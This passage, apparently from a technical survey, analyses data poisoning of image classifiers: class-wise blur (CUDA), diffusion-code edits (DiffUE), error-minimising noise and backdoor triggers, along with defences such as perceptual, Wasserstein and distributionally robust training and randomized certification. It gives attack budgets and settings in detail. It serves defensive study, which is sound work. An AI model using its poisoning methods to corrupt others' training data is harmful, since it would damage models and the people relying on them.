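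Perceptual training easily stopped WaNet, but so did all the other kinds. Training on both perceptual and l-infinity changes also stopped the Hello Kitty trigger, but neither of the patches. Spatial training cut the attack success rate of one patch, a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard, from 100% to 3%, with 84.2% accuracy on clean pictures. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving pixels breaks up a patch, whereas perceptual and l-infinity changes leave its shape intact. Laidlaw and colleagues also point out that a visible patch may lie outside any reasonable LPIPS ball.

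The final method combined l-infinity and spatial changes and left out perceptual ones. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, it cut the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. The 2023 journal version by Gao and colleagues drops the perceptual tests and keeps the other three kinds of training.

These results provide little evidence about availability poisoning, which needs no trigger. The perceptual training was self-bounded, meaning that the network being trained also measured the perceptual distance. Gao and colleagues didn't compare it with training bounded by a fixed network, so their experiment could not have shown whether the backdoors distorted the distance.

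No work published up to December 2026 appears to use adversarial training inside an SSIM or LPIPS ball on unlearnable examples. Recent papers still use norm balls. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), for example, tests its noise on CIFAR-10 at four training radii. At 2/255, networks reached 78.2% accuracy on the protected data and 88.3% on clean data. At 8/255 the gap was much smaller, with 79.3% on the protected data and 80.6% on clean data.

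*A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) comes closer. It criticizes adversarial training for staying within the norm-bounded set of changes that the attacker assumes, and instead searches a wide range of image transformations for those that most increase the loss. This removes the norm ball but does not replace it with a perceptual one. The theorem would apply only if the permitted transformations could turn each poisoned image back into its original, which the method does not ensure.

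Attackers have also begun to use more than pixel noise. In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimise one change to the pixels and another to the colours, and report better protection than 12 earlier methods under seven defences. Perceptual training might work well against this attack, since it withstood test-time recolouring better than training against norm-bounded changes did.

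### An experiment on unlearnable pictures

A useful experiment would start with four versions of CIFAR-10: one clean, one with error-minimising noise within 8/255, one with the same kind of noise inside an LPIPS ball, and one with altered colours. People should find the three poisons equally visible in a same-or-different test. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) shows why visibility should be matched, since larger budgets made its noise more effective but also visibly damaged the pictures.

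The researchers would then train on each version, measuring distance with three different networks: the classifier itself, an AlexNet trained on the same poisoned pictures, and an AlexNet trained on clean pictures from elsewhere. They would need to test several radii for each, and run l-infinity training for comparison. They should report every result beside the accuracy that the same training reaches on clean data, as *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* does. Otherwise, nobody could separate the accuracy lost to the poison from the accuracy lost to the defence.

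They should also use the classifier's own activations to measure how far each original is from its poisoned version at the start and end of training. If the originals drift out of the ball and clean accuracy falls with the self-bounded distance but not with the clean AlexNet, the poison has corrupted the distance. With four radii, the perceptual part takes 48 training runs, or about 24 days on one graphics card at the speed Laidlaw and colleagues report.

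## Class-wise blur and semantic edits that norm bounds do not describe

Most of the poisons covered so far add something faint to each picture. CUDA instead blurs the pictures, with a different blur for each class. DiffUE uses a generative network to redraw each picture with slightly different lighting or tone. Neither method directly limits how far a pixel may change, so both are hard to describe with norm balls, and it isn't obvious that SSIM, LPIPS or Wasserstein limits would describe them any better.

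### One blur filter per class

*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) alters pictures with a filter, a small grid of weights used to replace each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. For each class in CIFAR-10, it sets one randomly chosen weight in a 3 by 3 grid to 1 and draws the other eight at random between 0 and 0.3. It applies that filter to every picture in the class, then divides each picture by its largest value so that nothing is brighter than white. If the weight of 1 is off-centre, the filter also shifts the picture by a pixel. Because the method uses no neural network, processing the whole dataset takes 11 seconds, compared with 22.6 hours for the noise from *Robust Unlearnable Examples*.

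A network learns the filter because detecting it is much easier than recognising an animal. In a single row of pixels, for example, the weights (a, 1, a) turn a bright dot (0, 100, 0) into (100a, 100, 100a). If a is 0.1 for cats and 0.3 for dogs, the dot becomes (10, 100, 10) in a cat picture and (30, 100, 30) in a dog picture. The filter softens every edge in every cat picture in the same way, so the network can tell the class from almost any small patch.

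The experiments support this explanation. A ResNet-18 trained on the blurred pictures classified about 20% of clean test pictures correctly. When Sadasivan and colleagues blurred each test picture with its own class's filter, accuracy rose to 99.91%, and when they used the next class's filter, it fell to 2.53%. Blurring alone does little damage, since a network trained on pictures all blurred with the same filter reached 90.5%, against 94.7% for clean data.

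They also prove that, for two classes of normally distributed data, a suitable pair of filters makes the best classifier for blurred data less accurate on clean data than the best classifier for clean data. This is true almost by definition, because no classifier can beat the best one for clean data, so the measured drop in accuracy is much better evidence.

### Adversarial training on blurred pictures

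| Training on blurred CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.5% |
| l-infinity, radius 4/255 | 44.4% |
| l-infinity, radius 8/255 | 32.9% |
| l-infinity, radius 16/255 | 19.3% |
| l2, radius 0.25 | 39.1% |
| l2, radius 0.5 | 51.2% |
| l2, radius 0.75 | 51.1% |

Adversarial training with a larger l-infinity radius lowers accuracy on CUDA data. Sadasivan and colleagues found the opposite with the noise from *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, where increasing the radius from 4/255 to 8/255 raised accuracy from 48.2% to 78.7%. Adversarial training has a guarantee only if the clean original lies within the training radius, and CUDA's originals lie far outside it. In *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) measured CUDA's average change to a CIFAR-10 picture as 0.54 in l-infinity, or about 138/255, and 6.63 in l2, nearly four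 times the maximum for noise bounded by 8/255. An l-infinity ball of radius 138/255 around a picture would contain pictures of every other class.

Sadasivan and colleagues also tried adversarial training with a better-matched set of changes, replacing added noise with the filter that most increased the loss on each class. This reached about 78% accuracy against a weaker blur, with weights up to 0.1, but no more than 46.2% against the standard one. The theorem by Tao and colleagues would apply if one of the permitted filters restored the original picture. But a 7 by 7 pixel filter, the largest Sadasivan and colleagues tried, generally cannot undo a 3 by 3 blur exactly, and a strong blur may erase some detail altogether.

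As with other unlearnable examples, a modest share of clean data is enough for a model to learn well. With 80% of CIFAR-10 blurred, ordinary training on the full dataset reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for training on the clean 20% alone.

### Getting the content back

*Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) reports success against another kind of unlearnable data but concludes that CUDA needs more specialised transformations. Kim and Sandoval-Segura found that two simple transformations used together work fairly well against CUDA. They first sharpen each training picture with a filter whose weights vary randomly around fixed values, so that pictures of one class no longer share exactly the same blur. They then split the picture into spatial frequencies and keep only about the lowest 30%, which removes the finest detail.

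| Treatment of blurred pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3% | 17.3% | 2.7% |
| Random sharpening | 29.0% | 27.3% | 6.3% |
| Frequency filtering | 37.5% | 21.1% | 40.8% |
| Fixed sharpening and filtering | 72.6% | 50.9% | 42.6% |
| Random sharpening and filtering | 78.5% | 53.3% | 43.1% |
| Clean pictures, no treatment | 94.3% | 74.4% | 81.8% |

Fixed sharpening alone achieves most of the gain, so randomness matters less than the method's name implies. Kim and Sandoval-Segura also compared several cut-offs and found that 30 to 40% worked best for the small images and 5% for ImageNet-100. A learner without clean test images would have to guess the cut-off.

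Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples*, scramble the fine detail instead. Their defence, COIN, replaces each pixel with the value at a random point up to two pixels away in each direction, calculated by averaging the four pixels nearest to that point. Over four types of network, COIN raised average accuracy on blurred CIFAR-10 from 24.9% to 72.4%, compared with 47.0% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, it raised the average from 13.4% to 47.4%. COIN did about as well against two new attacks that blur only horizontally or only vertically, and it also raised accuracy on One-Pixel Shortcut from 28.4% to 80.1%.

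On ImageNet-100, COIN averaged 37.5%, barely above the 36.6% for adversarial training. CUDA uses 9 by 9 filters on these larger pictures, and COIN moves pixels by at most two places, which may not disturb such a wide blur enough. Results from different papers are hard to compare here, because a ResNet-18 trained on blurred ImageNet-100 with no defence scored 9.0% for Sadasivan and colleagues, 2.7% for Kim and Sandoval-Segura and 25.7% for Li and colleagues.

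COIN is meant only for blurred data, so Li and colleagues built a detector to decide when to use it. The detector looks for the dark borders of CUDA's pictures by adding up the brightness along the four edges. The borders are probably dark because the filter treats everything outside the frame as black. The detector was right about 89% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% of the time on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. But every picture in these tests was poisoned, half by blurring and half by other methods, so the tests didn't measure how often it would flag a clean photo. An attacker could also avoid the dark borders by extending each picture with mirrored pixels before blurring it.

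### Limits that could contain the blur

A Wasserstein ball is the most natural way to bound the blur, since blurring moves light to neighbouring pixels. When the weight of 1 in CUDA's 3 by 3 filter is in the centre and the other weights are average, the filter moves a little over half of each pixel's light. Within one colour channel, light then moves at most 0.66 pixels on average. With the 1 in a corner, this limit is about 1.2 pixels. CUDA also changes the total brightness, so the distance would have to ignore overall brightness, as the original definition by Wong and colleagues does.

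A Wasserstein ball large enough to contain CUDA's blurs would give no useful guarantee, because the CIFAR-10 network that Hu and colleagues trained against Wasserstein attacks already failed on about half of all pictures at a distance of 0.1. This kind of training is still worth trying on CUDA because the network did better on blurred test pictures.

A large enough LPIPS ball could also contain the blur, but Sadasivan and colleagues don't report LPIPS, so the necessary radius is unknown. Even at a radius of 0.5, perceptual training gives almost no guarantee, and with the self-bounded version the sharp originals might move outside the ball.

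People would probably accept CUDA images as correctly labelled, because the objects remain recognisable. The images would not pass as unaltered, and Sadasivan and colleagues did not study whether owners would post them. They point out that ordinary photos are often blurred too, so a reviewer who sees one blurred picture has little reason to suspect poisoning.

### Editing the code instead of the pixels

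*DiffUE* (Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion autoencoder, a network that turns a picture into two codes and can rebuild the picture from them. The first code is a list of 512 numbers for overall properties such as lighting or hair, and the second holds fine detail. DiffUE changes only the first code, using projected gradient steps to bring a classifier's loss on the rebuilt picture close to zero. Ordinary error-minimising noise has the same goal, but DiffUE limits the change to the code instead of the change to the pixels. Each number in the code may move by at most 0.20 for CIFAR-10 and 0.35 for ImageNet.

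| CIFAR-10 training pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial, 2/255 | Adversarial, 4/255 | Diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.6% | 89.2% | 86.9% | 91.2% |
| Error-minimising noise | 12.0% | 21.0% | 77.0% | 90.3% |
| DiffUE | 10.8% | 12.6% | 17.1% | 34.0% |

Purification, which cleans the images with a diffusion model before training, works very well on noise. It does worse on DiffUE, which makes sense because a diffusion model also produced these images and they contain little that looks unnatural. Converting the images to greyscale, compressing them or training with strong augmentations left accuracy below 20%.

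At 4/255, Meerza and colleagues report 64.6% accuracy for the noise from *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, but that paper itself reported 48.2% with the same budgets and type of network. DiffUE's lead would be smaller against the original figure, but still large.

### Budgets that conflict with the measurements

Meerza and colleagues say that their code limits correspond to a maximum pixel change of 4/255, half the 8/255 they allow the other methods. Their own PSNR figures rule this out, because the root-mean-square change can never exceed the largest change:

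root-mean-square change = 255 / 10^(PSNR/20)

If no pixel changes by more than 4, PSNR must be at least 36.1 dB. DiffUE's pictures average 32.9 dB on ImageNet, which implies a typical change of about 5.8, so some pixels must change by more than 4. A likely reason is that DiffUE set the limit by altering 50 of the 512 numbers in the code and measuring the effect on the pixels, while the attack itself can alter all 512.

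The baselines have the same problem. If no pixel value changes by more than 8/255, the PSNR must be at least 30.1 dB, but error-minimising noise averages 29.1 dB. The noise from *Robust Unlearnable Examples* averages 23.3 dB, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 17/255. There is therefore no support for the claim that DiffUE does more with half the budget, or for comparisons of visual quality at the stated budgets.

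This also affects how to interpret the adversarial training results. If the typical change is near 6/255, as on ImageNet, a learner who trains at 4/255 searches a ball that doesn't contain the original images. Meerza and colleagues did not test a larger radius. DiffUE's average l2 change on ImageNet is smaller than an l-infinity budget of 8/255 would allow, so norm-based training may be able to counter it better than the accuracy figures suggest.

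### What 56 people thought of the pictures

DiffUE's average SSIM is 0.78 on ImageNet and 0.81 on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality photos of faces. These scores are better than those of the other three methods, but they correspond to a DSSIM of 0.11 and 0.09, at least 13 times Fawkes's budget.

DiffUE's pictures did much better with human raters than on SSIM. Meerza and colleagues recruited 56 photographers, digital artists and content creators, and showed each of them 20 sets of pictures, with an original and four altered versions in each set. Participants found 98.5% of DiffUE's pictures usable, the same as for the originals, and rated their naturalness 4.65 out of 5, against 4.90 for the originals. Pictures with error-minimising noise scored 56.5% and 3.76. Participants found 19.2% of the pictures with noise from *Robust Unlearnable Examples* usable.

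The comparison with noise is unreliable because the study used a stated budget of 4/255 for the other methods, while the accuracy tests used 8/255. The smaller budget should favour the noise, but if the true budgets were again higher than stated, participants may have judged much stronger noise than intended. The high rating for DiffUE itself is more convincing. It indicates that the edited photos are good enough to use, which is what matters to someone posting them, but it doesn't show whether people could tell an edited photo from the original.

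Human judgement may be the only limit that fits everything DiffUE can do. One variant pushes the edit in a chosen direction, such as giving someone curly or black hair. Viewers would notice the change at once, but the image's owner might like it. An LPIPS ball large enough to contain a new hairstyle would also contain many other changes, though a moderate-sized ball might contain the subtler default edits. Meerza and colleagues report no LPIPS values. A Wasserstein ball suits DiffUE badly because a gentle change of lighting can move light across the whole picture.

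A learner could also search the autoencoder's code directly for the worst change of up to 0.20 in each number, and train on the resulting picture. The theorem would then apply if encoding the edited picture and reversing the edit gave back the original, but they do so only approximately. Each search step would have to run the diffusion decoder, so this would be very slow, and Meerza and colleagues did not try it.

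### Networks that already know what objects look like

Nearly all these results come from networks that start with random parameters, but developers often start from a network pretrained on a large dataset such as ImageNet. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *When Priors Backfire* that pretraining alone undoes much of the protection. Error-minimising noise held a ResNet-18 to 16.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when training started from scratch, but a pretrained one reached 61.8%, compared with 84.1% on clean pictures. Accuracy fell step by step as the researchers replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones. A pretrained network already has features that separate animals from trucks, so the added pattern is no longer so much easier to learn than the pictures' content.

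*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to the early layers. Error-minimising noise left accuracy at 64.9% when the first two of four blocks were frozen at their pretrained values, and at 43.2% when the last two were frozen. The pretrained early layers respond mainly to broad shapes, where natural pictures have most of their energy. The noise is relatively strong in fine detail, so little of it gets through.

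Attackers can adapt to this without a larger budget. BAIT, a method by Li and colleagues, adds the pattern for one class to pictures of another and adjusts it until a pretrained network predicts the pattern's class instead of the true one. It cut the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.4%. Generating error-minimising noise with a pretrained network had almost no effect, leaving accuracy at 59.8%. Very heavy JPEG compression undid most of BAIT's effect, bringing accuracy back to 68.1%, compared with 74.0% for clean pictures compressed equally hard.

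Wang and colleagues generate noise with a stand-in network while training its early layers to preserve the relations between channels that a pretrained network finds in the clean picture. The noise therefore has to take effect through layers that respond to natural content. With early layers frozen, this noise held CIFAR-10 accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 65.2% for error-minimising noise. Protection was weaker, with accuracy rising to 55.3%, when they pretrained the early layers especially strongly to recognise objects.

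This noise stays within an l-infinity ball of radius 8/255, as BAIT does, despite the word "semantic" in the title. The same ball therefore contains both noise that has little effect on a pretrained network and noise that ruins it. Pretraining on trusted data is an easy partial defence, but a learner can't tell from the norm bound how well it will work.

CUDA seems to withstand pretraining better than ordinary noise does. When Sadasivan and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on blurred CIFAR-10, it reached 42.4% accuracy, compared with 94.2% on clean images. Retraining only the last layer gave 48.2%. Blurring changes broad shapes as well as fine detail, so early layers that filter out noise would probably let much of the blur through.

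## Guarantees when only the average change is limited

A W1 limit caps the average change to the examples in a dataset, so an attacker can leave most pictures alone and change a few beyond recognition. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training pictures, with pixel values from 0 to 1. If an l2 limit of 0.1 applies to each picture, an attacker who spreads the change evenly alters each value by less than half a brightness step. If the limit applies only to the average, the changes across all the pictures can total 5,000. The largest possible change to one picture, from all black to all white, has an l2 size of 55.4, so the attacker can replace at least 90 pictures with any others, such as swapping a cat for a truck while keeping the label "cat".

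Ninety pictures are 0.18% of the training set. That share is negligible for availability poisoning but may be enough for a targeted attack. A bound on average accuracy doesn't rule out a targeted attack under either kind of limit.

If an attack changes each picture by at most ε, the average change is also at most ε. A W1 guarantee therefore covers every attack that a W∞ guarantee covers at the same ε, and is harder to obtain.

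### Training against the worst nearby distribution

Distributionally robust training looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the worst distribution in a W1 ball around the available data:

min over θ of max over Q with W1(Q, D̂) ≤ ε of E_Q[ L(θ, x, y) ]

D̂ is the poisoned data. If the attacker's W1 budget is at most ε, the clean distribution is one of the candidates Q, so the model's average loss on clean data can't exceed the inner maximum. Tao and colleagues give the same kind of guarantee, but they limit the change to each picture instead of the average change.

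The inner problem looks harder than before, because the attacker now divides one budget among all the examples. A standard result replaces the shared budget with a price λ per unit of movement:

inner maximum = min over λ ≥ 0 of λε + E[ max over x′ of ( L(θ, x′, y) − λ · Δ(x, x′) ) ]

Each example can now be treated separately. The attacker moves a picture only if the extra loss exceeds the penalty for moving it, so many pictures may stay where they are. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018) fix the penalty in advance and train on the resulting pictures. For smooth losses, they prove that this gives moderate robustness with little extra computation or data. But a fixed penalty may be far from the best one for the learner's chosen budget, as Bai, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wasserstein Distributional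 Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*.

A simpler bound follows if the loss never changes by more than K times the distance an input moves. The smallest such K is the loss's Lipschitz constant. At a price of λ = K no move is worth making, so every example stays put and

worst average loss in the ball ≤ average loss on the poisoned data + K · ε

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) derives the same Kε from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem. According to this theorem, W1 is the largest difference between a function's averages on the two distributions, among all functions with a slope of at most 1.

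Suppose a linear model predicts a number y as w · x, its loss is |y − w · x|, and the attacker changes only x. Then K is the length of w. With weights of 3 and 4, K is 5, so a budget of 0.1 adds at most 0.5 to the average error. If the attacker's distance is l-infinity instead of l2, K is 3 + 4 = 7. Minimising the bound therefore means keeping the weights small, a practice called regularisation that statisticians have long used for other reasons. Squared error has no finite K unless the data are bounded, because its slope keeps growing with the error.

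### Poisoned regression

In *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Farokhi uses this bound to train a model on data that includes false records added by an attacker. If the ball is large enough to contain the original distribution, without the false records, the guarantee limits the model's expected loss on that distribution.

Suppose 5% of the records are false and no two possible records are more than 2 apart. The false records then account for a W1 distance of at most 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. The ball must also cover the distance between a finite sample and the distribution it comes from, which can be a bigger problem. Kuhn and colleagues report that with N samples of m numbers each, this second distance shrinks no faster than N to the power −1/m. With 12 numbers per record, halving it takes about 4,000 times as much data. Pictures effectively vary in fewer ways than they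 have pixels, but a published estimate for CIFAR-10 is still 26 ways, and at that number halving the distance takes 67 million times as many pictures. A learner can avoid needing this much data by requiring only that the ball contain the clean training set, and then estimating separately how well the model generalises to new data.

Farokhi tested linear and logistic regression on three standard datasets, Wine Quality, Boston Housing and Adult (census records). The regularised models outperformed ordinary ones under heavy poisoning but did worse on clean data. The paper appeared in a journal a year later as *Why Does Regularization Help with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks?* (2021). Its main contribution is an explanation of why regularisation, which many people already use, should also help against poisoning.

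### The Lipschitz constant of a deep network

Farokhi left neural networks to future work, and the bound is much weaker for them. The easiest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the largest factors by which each layer can stretch distances. If each of 18 layers can double distances, the product is 262,144. At ε = 0.1, the bound then adds about 26,000 to the average loss, whereas a network that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3.

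The true constant may be far smaller than this product, but it still depends on the steepest point over all possible inputs, including ones that look nothing like a photo. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023) note in *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* that Lipschitz constants can grow rapidly in deep networks. Accuracy is even harder to bound this way because it jumps from right to wrong at the border between two classes, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

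### What attackers gain from a shared budget

A loose upper bound doesn't prove that a network is fragile. An attack gives a lower bound, because the true worst case is at least as bad as the harm the attack does. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, built such attacks for test pictures. The attacks search for the nearest misclassified version of each picture, then work out how best to divide the shared budget among the pictures.

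Suppose four pictures need changes of 2, 6, 9 and 30, in units of 1/255, before a network gets them wrong. A limit of 8 on each picture lets an attacker fool the network on the first two. A W1 limit of 8 applies to the average change, so the changes can total 32. The first three pictures use 17, and the remaining 15 is enough for half of the fourth, whose altered and original versions each get half the weight. The error is then 3.5 out of 4, compared with 2 out of 4 under the per-picture limit. A W2 limit of 8 applies to the root-mean-square change, which counts large changes more heavily, and gives an error of 3.15 out of 4.

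The difference is just as large on real networks. Le and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that was trained to resist attacks and classified 84.6% of clean pictures correctly. With an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the strongest attacks cut its accuracy to 55.5% under a W∞ limit, 25.2% under W2 and 12.9% under W1. With their own search method, accuracy under W1 averaged 18.0% across ten CIFAR-10 networks.

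These experiments didn't corrupt the training data, but their results also limit the accuracy that a W1 guarantee could give someone who trains on poisoned pictures. Even with clean training data, the guaranteed accuracy for the first network could be no higher than 12.9%, barely above guessing, compared with up to 55.5% under a limit on each picture. A learner with good reason to think that the attacker changed every picture by at most 8/255 should therefore assume that limit rather than the weaker one on the average.

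Le and colleagues also prove that the usual training loss, cross-entropy, can favour the less accurate model. Suppose one network always gives the true class a probability of 11% and each of the nine other classes slightly less than 10%. Its predictions are always right, but its loss is 2.2. A second network always gives the true class 49% and one wrong class 51%, so it is always wrong, yet its loss is 0.7. If neither network's output changes under any permitted attack, distributionally robust training selects the second. Real networks are rarely so extreme, but the researchers did find pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the one with the lower worst-case loss had the higher worst-case error.

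### Distributional adversarial training

Bai and colleagues train networks against W2 attacks on test pictures. For a small budget δ and l-infinity changes, they use the approximation

worst average loss ≈ average loss + δ · √( E[ ‖∇ₓL‖₁² ] )

This resembles the Lipschitz bound, but it uses the root-mean-square slope at the actual pictures instead of the steepest slope anywhere. The result is much smaller, but it is no longer a guarantee. The attack moves each picture in proportion to the slope there. It leaves unchanged the pictures that the network already gets wrong, so it uses none of the allowed change on them.

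Since the right share of the budget for one picture depends on the slopes of all the others, an exact attack would have to go through the whole training set after every update. Bai and colleagues instead estimate the average slope from a random tenth of the data. They fine-tuned five networks that already resisted ordinary attacks, for at most 20 passes through CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy under W2 attack rose by 1.2 to 9.7 percentage points, reaching 50.5% to 58.0%. Accuracy under attacks with a limit on each picture rose by two to three points for the two networks originally trained only on CIFAR-10, and fell by one to three points for the three trained with extra data. All five lost some accuracy on clean pictures.

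Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, address sampling error, which a Wasserstein ball handles badly. Networks trained by an existing Wasserstein method peaked at 53.2% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 test pictures, then fell to 46.6% by the end of training. Liu and colleagues let the imagined attacker move the training pictures and then change each one's weight. Their networks peaked lower, at 52.0%, but finished at 48.6%.

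They also prove that, with high probability, a model's loss on the true distribution is no more than its training loss under this double attack. The probability depends on how many small balls are needed to cover the space of possible pictures. They argue that this number is manageable because CIFAR-10 pictures vary in only about 26 independent ways. But if each of these spans the full range of brightness, a budget of 8/255 requires roughly 32²⁶ balls, or about 10³⁹, and the theorem needs more training pictures than that. It therefore guarantees nothing for any real dataset, and the measured improvement is better evidence.

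Neither team trained on poisoned data. Their methods might help a learner whose training images an attacker has altered, since the inner maximisation searches around whatever images it is given. However, nobody appears to have tested this on unlearnable examples.

### Adding noise to the inputs

Kumar and colleagues get a guarantee for deep networks without a Lipschitz constant. Before classifying a picture, the defender adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and takes the network's answer for that noisy picture. If the clean and poisoned distributions are within W1 distance ε in l2, then for any network at all

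| accuracy on clean data − accuracy on poisoned data | ≤ erf( ε / (2√2σ) )

where both accuracies include the noise. The error function erf rises from 0 towards 1, and the right-hand side equals 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1.

The proof starts from a transport plan that pairs every clean picture with a poisoned one of the same label, at an average distance of at most ε. Adding noise to a picture gives a distribution of possible inputs, and the network's chance of being right on that picture is the probability that it classifies an input from this distribution correctly. For the two pictures in a pair, these probabilities differ by at most the part of one distribution that doesn't overlap with the other, which is 2Φ(t/2σ) − 1 when the pictures are a distance t apart.

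The last step is to average over all the pairs. The curve 2Φ(t/2σ) − 1 is concave (it rises more and more slowly as t grows), so its average over the pairs is at most its value at the average distance.

Concavity also removes the advantage that a shared budget gave the attacker. Moving one picture in a hundred by 10 uses an average budget of 0.1 but can change accuracy by at most one percentage point. With σ = 0.4, moving every picture by 0.1 might change it by ten points. The bound is largest when every picture moves by exactly ε, so the method gives the same guarantee against a W1 attacker as against a W∞ attacker with the same ε.

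That price is high, though:

| W1 distance ε, in l2 | Largest possible gap in accuracy at σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 47 points |
| 1.0 | 79 points |
| 1.74 | 97 points |

The last row is the largest l2 size of an 8/255 change on CIFAR-10. Even if a network classified every poisoned picture correctly, its guaranteed accuracy on clean pictures would be 3%, well below random guessing. More noise shrinks the gap between the two accuracies, but reducing it to 10 points at ε = 1.74 requires a σ of about 6.9, nearly seven times the full range from black to white. Noise with σ = 0.4 already changes a typical pixel value by about 100 out of 255.

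### Unlearnable pictures under the noise

The theorem applies directly to unlearnable examples because it limits the gap between a network's accuracy on protected pictures and on clean ones. A learner can hold back some of the protected pictures, measure the noisy network's accuracy on them, and subtract the theorem's bound on the gap to get a minimum accuracy on clean pictures. If accuracy on the held-out pictures is 80% and ε = 0.1, the minimum at σ = 0.4 is about 70%, less a small allowance for sampling error.

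The theorem doesn't guarantee that either accuracy will be high. An attack like Wen and colleagues' entangled features could lower both without contradicting the theorem.

The earlier version of the work, *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, tests the error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues on CIFAR-10. The researchers changed the attack in two ways. They limited each picture's change in l2 instead of l-infinity, so that the budget would also limit the W1 distance. They also trained a stand-in network on 20,000 pictures, discarded those pictures, froze the network, and used it to alter each released picture separately, instead of optimising the noise for all the pictures together.

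The network is frozen so that the change to one picture doesn't depend on the others. Otherwise the held-out pictures would no longer be independent samples, and accuracy on them would be a poor basis for a guarantee. The researchers argue that the restriction is realistic for something like a camera that protects photos as it takes them, since it has few pictures to learn from. The restriction still allows simple attacks, such as one pattern per class, as long as the attacker chose the patterns before seeing the released pictures.

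The modified attack still worked well against an ordinary network, which had high accuracy on held-out poisoned images and low accuracy on clean ones. With noise of σ = 0.4 in training and testing, the two accuracies stayed close, even when the attacker had a large budget and designed the changes with the noise in mind. But the noise substantially reduced both accuracies.

Kumar and colleagues call this a hardness result for unlearnable data, but the theorem is too weak for that at the budgets people actually use, where it would allow a gap of 97 points. The experiment is more encouraging than the proof. However, the attacker averaged over only eight noise samples, which made the attack much less effective when the noise was strong, so an attacker who could average over more samples might open a wider gap.

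### Colour shifts

The same proof works for other distances, as long as the defender randomises in a way that suits the distance. For colour, Kumar and colleagues multiply a picture's red, green and blue values by 2^a, 2^b and 2^c, then rescale the picture so that its brightest value is 1. The size of the shift is the length of (a, b, c). A shift of (1, −1, 0) has a size of 1.41, and doubles red and halves green before rescaling. It turns a white pixel into (1, 0.25, 0.5), a strong pink, and moves an all-white CIFAR-10 picture by 28.8 in l2, more than 16 times the 1.74 in the table.

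The defender adds noise to a, b and c instead of to the pixels. A picture stays recognisable with far more noise on these three numbers than on its 3,072 pixel values. With a σ of 10, one of the values Kumar and colleagues used, this shift can change accuracy by at most 5.6 points.

An even simpler method does better. The defender picks one of the three colour channels at random, scales it so that its brightest value is 1, and discards the other two. A colour shift only multiplies each channel by a constant, and the scaling cancels that constant, so the shift has no effect on the result. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* reports a guaranteed accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10 for colour shifts of any size. Randomly rotating the hues gives a similar result, 87.9%, for hue shifts.

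These certificates cover shifted test pictures, and the researchers didn't try them on poisoned training data. The same argument should apply there, because a learner who used the single-channel method during training would see the same pictures whether or not an attacker had tinted them. The method would therefore remove a poison that gives each class its own tint, apart from small rounding errors.

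However, this guarantee covers only colour shifts. If an attacker also adds any pixel noise, no colour shift turns the clean picture into the poisoned one, so the distance between them is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies. MetaPoison combines recolouring with pixel noise in this way.

Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that the distances they use may not suit more complex changes, such as perceptual ones. In principle, the theorem could cover Laidlaw and colleagues' version of LPIPS. A learner would run each picture through a fixed network, add the noise to the activations, and classify the result. But keeping the gap to 10 points at an LPIPS budget of 0.5 would require noise with a σ of about 2 on every activation, while the full vector of AlexNet's rescaled activations has an l2 norm of only about 2.2.

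## Estimation when every training example may have moved

Every certificate so far applies to a particular way of training a classifier, so a better method might achieve more. For simpler tasks, such as estimating an average or fitting a line, statisticians have worked out how well the best possible method can do when an attacker has moved all the data, and even that method cannot repair all the damage.

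### Replaced examples and moved examples

In the model that Huber introduced in 1964, a share ε of the examples comes from an arbitrary distribution and the rest stay as they were. (This ε is a share of the data, not a distance.) Under Wasserstein contamination, the attacker may move every example, by at most ρ on average. If X is a clean example and X′ the version the learner sees, the two limits are

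P(X ≠ X′) ≤ ε  and  E[ ‖X − X′‖ ] ≤ ρ

In *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, Chao and Dobriban (2023) illustrate the Wasserstein limit with hospitals that photograph tissue samples to look for cancer. Each hospital's equipment changes all its pictures slightly, without producing outliers. Faint noise on every training picture is the same kind of corruption.

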